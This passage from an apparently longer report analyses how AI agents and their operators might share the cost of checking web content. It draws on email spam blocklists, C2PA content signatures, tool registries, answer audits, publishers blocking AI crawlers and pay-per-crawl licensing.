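Each operator would rather let somebody else pay for checking, as in Varian's analysis of shared effort. Suppose an expert's verdict on a page would be worth 50 cents to each of 500 operators and five cents to each of another 500. Together they would gain $275 from a $100 check, but none of them would buy it alone. A 20-cent subscription would cover the cost if only the first group paid it. The second group would miss a verdict worth $25 to them in total, although sharing it with them would cost almost nothing.

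Agents that share a check also share its mistakes. If 1,000 agents make separate checks that are right 90% of the time, about 100 of them get the page wrong. If they share one such check, there is a one in ten chance that all 1,000 get it wrong.

Publishers could take on some of the work of checking. Ma proposes "blueprints" for scientific papers, in which the author lists the claims, evidence and assumptions and records how they support one another. If a blueprint takes the author an extra hour worth $60 and saves each reader ten minutes worth $10, it pays for itself after six readers. Ma has built only a prototype, and a dishonest author could fill a blueprint with invented evidence.

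### Blocklists and sender authentication in email

Email administrators began sharing checks in the 1990s. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe how volunteers built blocklists, databases of internet addresses that send spam. A receiving server looks up the sender's address before it accepts a message. Any server operator could use the lists, the criteria were fairly open, and a blocked sender could argue for removal. But the lists sometimes covered a whole range of addresses and cut off innocent senders in the same region.

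Authentication, which came later, deals with forged senders. Under the Sender Policy Framework (SPF), a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its email. DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a digital signature that the receiver can verify with a key the domain publishes. A third standard, DMARC, lets the owner tell receivers whether to accept, quarantine or reject messages that fail these tests.

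A spammer can pass all three tests with a newly bought domain. Authentication is still useful because it lets receivers attach a reputation to a domain, but they need other evidence to decide what that reputation should be. *Shining Light into the Tunnel* (2024) examined spam relayed through home internet connections, which spammers use partly to get around blocklists. It reports that receiving servers rejected 76% of the messages that spammers managed to send. Content filters accounted for about 69% of the failed deliveries, blocklists for 30% and authentication for 0.3%.

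Many domain owners also publish a DMARC record without asking receivers to do anything. In July 2026, only 46.9% of the 458,467 popular domains with a record asked receivers to quarantine or reject all failing messages (Berezin, 2026, *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*). Google and Yahoo began requiring a record from bulk senders in 2024, and many owners did the minimum. An AI provider that rewarded websites just for having a signature could expect the same response.

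As spam grew, large email providers came to rely on filters trained on messages from all their customers. Suppose a spammer sends each version of a message to one mailbox in 10,000. A provider with a billion mailboxes receives 100,000 copies and can learn to recognise the message from the first few hundred. A company with 500 mailboxes will probably receive none, and if one does arrive, the company has no other copies to compare it with. Rao and Reiley conclude that such economies of scale helped concentrate email among a few providers.

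The share of popular email-receiving domains that run their own mail server fell from 44.6% in 2016 to 22.4% in July 2026, according to Berezin, although the older figure comes from a different list of popular sites. Google now receives the mail for 21.8% of these domains and Microsoft for 16.8%. *Who's Got Your Mail?* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2021) found that a handful of companies had gained market share over the previous four years. Email hosting is less concentrated among small websites. *State of Email DNS 2026* (DNS Archive, 2026), which covers 30 million domains, found that companies other than Google and Microsoft provide about three-quarters of email hosting. Spam explains only part of the move away from self-run mail servers, since many firms would rather not run one anyway.

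This change benefited ordinary users, who now receive much less spam, but small senders lost the ability to find out why a provider had rejected their mail and dispute the decision. The large providers' filters are secret, and the main industry forum for delivery standards limits its membership and does not publish its proceedings. A commenter on Berezin's article who runs mail servers for family members wrote that Google usually marks their messages as spam and that Hotmail says they are on a blocklist. Berezin replied that the list is probably Microsoft's own and that requests for removal sometimes get no answer.

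Gamba and colleagues do not claim that better filtering required this loss of influence. A shared service for AI agents could keep its detection methods secret and still give each blocked publisher a reason and a way to appeal.

### What a signature proves

The best-known scheme for signing pictures, video and documents comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. Provenance means verifiable evidence of who published an item and whether anyone altered it. C2PA (2025) describes a process that works roughly like this:

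1. A camera, editing program or publisher's system records statements about a file, such as who created it and what edits they made.
2. It computes a fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the file, and adds this to the record.
3. It signs the record with a private key. A certificate identifies the key's owner.
4. The reader's software recomputes the fingerprint, verifies the signature and looks for the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted authorities.

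C2PA states that a valid signature does not make the signed statements true. The maker of the Apollo-9 could sign an article about its "quantum entanglement sensing", and the signature would correctly show who had made the claim. A site that is paid to publish articles can sign those too.

Signatures are more useful against impersonation. In the password manager example, a planted page might carry the name of a magazine that never reviewed the product. If the magazine signed all its reviews, an agent could tell that this one was fake. The web address already provides much of this protection, because the page is not on the magazine's site. A signature adds more when an article appears elsewhere, for instance in an email or on a site that republishes news.

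Few images carry such signatures. IPTC, a news industry standards body, looks for them mainly on news websites. Its *C2PA content credentials* (2026) reports signatures on 15 of 6,845 images (0.22%), four of them on IPTC's own site. OpenAI was the most frequent signer. One signature no longer matched its image, which usually happens when a delivery network recompresses the file. An operator that accepted only signed images would reject nearly all honest ones.

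The figure was higher in a Japanese sample, where the company Uravation found C2PA data in 5.8% of 31,734 images that people had submitted to its AI image checker, according to Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (2026). People probably submit images they suspect are AI-generated, and AI companies sign many of those. Among images with a record of AI generation, only 39.9% were rated highly likely to be AI-generated based on their appearance, so records can identify many AI-generated images that a check of appearance misses.

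More manufacturers and platforms are adopting the technology. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* (Content Authenticity Initiative, 2026), from a group that promotes the standard, reports that Google's Pixel 10 phone and a Sony video camera now include it. TikTok joined C2PA's steering committee in July (C2PA, 2026).

None of these figures covers text, which is most of what agents read. The standard now offers three ways to attach a signed record to text, as PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* explains. One uses invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. An operator that strips invisible characters to protect its agents from hidden commands would probably strip this record too.

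Somebody also has to decide whose signatures count. World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* says that certified authorities control which signals software treats as fully trusted. C2PA froze its interim list of certificates on 1 January 2026 in favour of an official one, although it still recognises content signed while an older certificate was valid. Signing can be dangerous for some honest sources. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) describes a documentary maker who wants to leak footage anonymously but whose editing software has her name and email address on file. If agents had to ignore unsigned material, they would ignore her footage if she left it unsigned to protect herself.

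### Vetted tools and audited answers

A registry of agent tools can go further than a signature by inspecting a tool before anyone installs it. If an inspection costs $500 and 10,000 operators install the tool, each operator's share is five cents. The verdict applies only to the version inspected. Weekly releases would require 52 inspections a year and raise each operator's annual share to $2.60, unless the registry inspected only the changes. The registry should also sign the exact version it approved, so that an agent can refuse an altered copy.

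If developers pay for inspections, a strict registry risks losing customers, and volunteer developers may not be able to afford the fee. Operators could pay instead, in proportion to how many tools they install. They would need to see why a tool was rejected, though the registry might keep details of a flaw private until the developer had fixed it.

A few companies already control the standard through which many agents connect to tools. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol in late 2024 and later gave it to a foundation whose governing board consists of AI platform companies. Gamba and colleagues object that users' organisations have no formal place on the board. These companies would also be well placed to choose which tools to list, though that is a separate role from controlling the protocol.

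Auditors can test an agent's answers without the company's permission, an advantage over the confidential audits of click filters that Wilbur and Zhu proposed. Researchers have tested automated financial advisers in a similar way. According to Gamba and colleagues, audits between about 2018 and 2020 found that some of the services' questions had no visible effect on a customer's risk category. Services that put a customer in the same category could also recommend very different portfolios.

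The choice of questions matters as much here as it did in the two audits of the Pravda network's influence. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) cites another NewsGuard audit, in which 28% of answers from 11 leading models contained false information, but that audit also used known false claims. To estimate how often an ordinary user gets a false answer, an auditor would need to know what people ask. Providers know this but can't publish their users' conversations. They could instead report how many questions fall under each subject, and the auditor could write its own questions in the same proportions.

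A useful audit is affordable. An auditor would need about 3,800 questions per system to have an 80% chance of telling a 2% error rate from a 3% one. If a person judged each answer for $1, auditing 13 systems every month would cost about $590,000 a year. Providers could share the bill according to their number of users, but somebody else should choose the auditor, because an auditor that depends on a provider for work has a reason to be lenient. The auditor should also keep its questions secret and replace them regularly, so that providers can't train their models on the test.

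### A market for lemons

Without published audits, careful operators may leave the market, as in the earlier example based on George Akerlof's theory. Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" (1970), named after American slang for bad used cars, also shows how a whole market can disappear. Suppose the values sellers place on their articles are spread evenly between $0 and $2, and each article is worth 50% more to a buyer than to its seller. Sellers know the quality of each article, but buyers know only the average.

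If buyers offer $1, only articles worth up to $1 to their owners are for sale. On average, these are worth 50 cents to their owners and 75 cents to buyers, so buyers lower their offer to 75 cents. Owners of the best articles then withdraw them, the average value falls, and buyers will pay only about 56 cents. This continues until trade stops, although every article is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems of good and bad quality. In its model, full disclosure of quality solves the problem.

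Something similar can happen to reviews. Suppose a review based on two weeks of testing a wristband costs $500 to produce, while an invented one costs one cent. If agents can't tell the two apart and each earns its publisher $100, only the invented review is profitable. The honest reviewer will stop testing wristbands even if readers would have paid for the results.

Good newspapers may still leave the open web, even though agents can often recognise them. *When Search Eats the Web* (Peyronnet, 2026) models publishers who depend on visits from search engines and lose them to AI answers. A publisher can respond by blocking AI crawlers, the programs that fetch pages for AI companies, and selling subscriptions or licences instead. Leaving costs every publisher the same, but better publishers earn more from it, so they have more reason to leave.

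Suppose a publisher of quality 1, the highest possible, would earn $10 from search visits if AI answers replaced none of them. Blocking the crawlers brings in $6, minus a fixed cost of $2. Income rises and falls in proportion to quality, but the $2 stays the same. If AI answers replace 80% of the visits, publishers face this choice:

| Publisher's quality | Income if it stays open | Income if it blocks |
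|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.5 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 0.25 | $0.50 | –$0.50 |

Every publisher with quality above 0.5 leaves. If quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, their departure lowers the average from 0.5 to 0.25. At these prices, nobody leaves until AI answers replace more than 60% of visits, and the best publishers leave first. Peyronnet calls this adverse selection but distinguishes it from Akerlof's version because everyone in the model can see each publisher's quality.

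The publishers who stay also have less money for new articles, and if AI answers take enough of their income, old material loses its value faster than they can replace it. Competition between AI companies makes this worse. If one of ten equal companies gives up $1 to keep publishers in business, and this is worth $3 to the ten together, the company that gave up the dollar gets back only 30 cents.

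The model leaves out planted content, and including it would make the result worse. An attacker earns money when an agent reads a planted page, so the attacker has no reason to block the crawler. If 1% of pages are planted and half the honest ones leave, the planted share rises to about 2%.

### Which sites turn crawlers away

Reputable news sites try to keep AI crawlers out much more often than misinformation sites do. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 reputable sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. They checked each site's robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers to stay away from some or all of its pages. They also posed as two of Anthropic's crawlers to see which sites refused to send a page.

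| | Reputable news | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Asks at least one AI crawler to stay out entirely | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| AI crawlers named in the file, on average | 15.5 | 0.77 |
| Refuses requests from ClaudeBot | 24.8% | 25.6% |
| Refuses requests from Anthropic-AI | 18.0% | 10.2% |

The first two rows cover only sites with a valid file. The share of reputable sites asking a crawler to stay out rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the share of misinformation sites doing so rose from 4.6% to 9.2%. Popularity alone doesn't explain the difference, since ten of the 14 most popular misinformation sites that the researchers could reach placed no restrictions on AI crawlers.

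The gap is much smaller among sites that actually refuse crawlers' requests, and it disappears for ClaudeBot. This matters if crawlers ignore robots.txt, which is voluntary, though earlier research found that major crawlers generally obey it. The researchers did not examine which sites ended up in any model's training data.

The study's most relevant crawler for agents is ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages in response to a user's request. By May 2025, about 45% of the reputable sites had asked it to stay out, compared with under 3% of the misinformation sites. Complying with these requests would raise the share of misinformation sites among the study's working sites that it could read from 17% to about 26%.

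This doesn't mean that 26% of what agents read is misinformation, because search engines favour some sites over others and one good article may be enough to answer a question. Most of the web is also still open to agents. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that only 6.5% of the top million websites blocked ChatGPT-User, compared with 10.6% for GPTBot, another OpenAI crawler.

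Agents probably get a worse selection of news than people do, but there is much less evidence of this for the web as a whole. The danger is greatest on subjects that only a few good publishers cover. If all of them block an agent, it faces the same kind of data void that helped the Pravda network, even though a person with a browser would find plenty of accurate articles. Peyronnet cites research in which publishers' withdrawal harmed models' knowledge of specialised subjects but not their general knowledge.

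### Paying publishers to stay

AI companies can buy a bulk licence, which gives their crawlers broad access to a publisher's archive for a lump sum. These licences take time and lawyers to negotiate, so they suit large publishers best. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (2026) describes an alternative in which software charges for each page a crawler requests. Cloudflare and Tollbit sell such systems, and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has begun to restrict crawlers under a pay-per-crawl arrangement.

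Licensed sources can also save an operator money on checks. If a publisher charges one cent a page and its editors are reliable enough for the agent to skip an 18-cent check, the operator saves 17 cents. In effect, all the publisher's customers share the cost of its editors' checking.

The price needs to depend on quality, so somebody still has to judge quality before setting it. In the example based on Peyronnet's model, the best publisher needs another $2 to stay open. A flat payment of $2 would keep every publisher open, but the worst would receive as much as the best. Payments proportional to quality would also keep them all open, at an average cost of $1. Flat fees could finance junk too. If each crawl earned a tenth of a cent, a page that cost one cent to write would make a profit after ten reads.

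There is little evidence yet on how many sites paid crawling has reopened, but licensing has changed which agents can read some sites. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* found news sites that blocked popular AI crawlers except the one run by a company they had a deal with. Two agents could then answer the same question differently because their operators had licensed different sources. A large AI provider can spread the cost of a licence over hundreds of millions of users, but a small competitor can't, so licensing may concentrate the market for agents much as spam filtering concentrated email.

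### Newcomers and corrupted checkers

The more agents rely on a checking service, the more an attacker can gain by corrupting it. If a false verdict earns the attacker an average of one cent per agent, the attacker could afford to spend up to $10 to corrupt a service used by 1,000 agents, or up to $10,000 for one used by a million. Sharing a check among more agents lowers the cost per agent, but the service then needs better protection against bribery and hacking.

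Part of the saving can pay for that protection. Three separate automated checks would cost 54 cents per page, which is almost nothing per agent when a million agents share them, and an attacker would have to corrupt two of the three to win a majority. The checkers would need different owners and different evidence, or one planted source could mislead them all.

New publishers face a different difficulty, because they can't build a record with agents that read only sites with two years of good behaviour. Operators could let agents use newcomers when little is at stake. If agents buy from unknown sellers in 5% of their $20 purchases, and 1% of those sellers are frauds, the average loss across all purchases is one cent. This would give honest newcomers a chance to earn a reputation, but it would give the same chance to attackers who behave well until they can cheat on a larger sale.

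Open lists make it easier for a newcomer to challenge a mistake. Volunteers maintain EasyList, which many ad blockers use, and anyone can read it, suggest a correction or start a separate version. But Gamba and colleagues report that wrong entries sometimes stayed on it for weeks or months. Attackers can also check a public list to see when they need a new domain. A service for agents could keep its full list private but tell each listed site why it was included and answer appeals within a fixed time.
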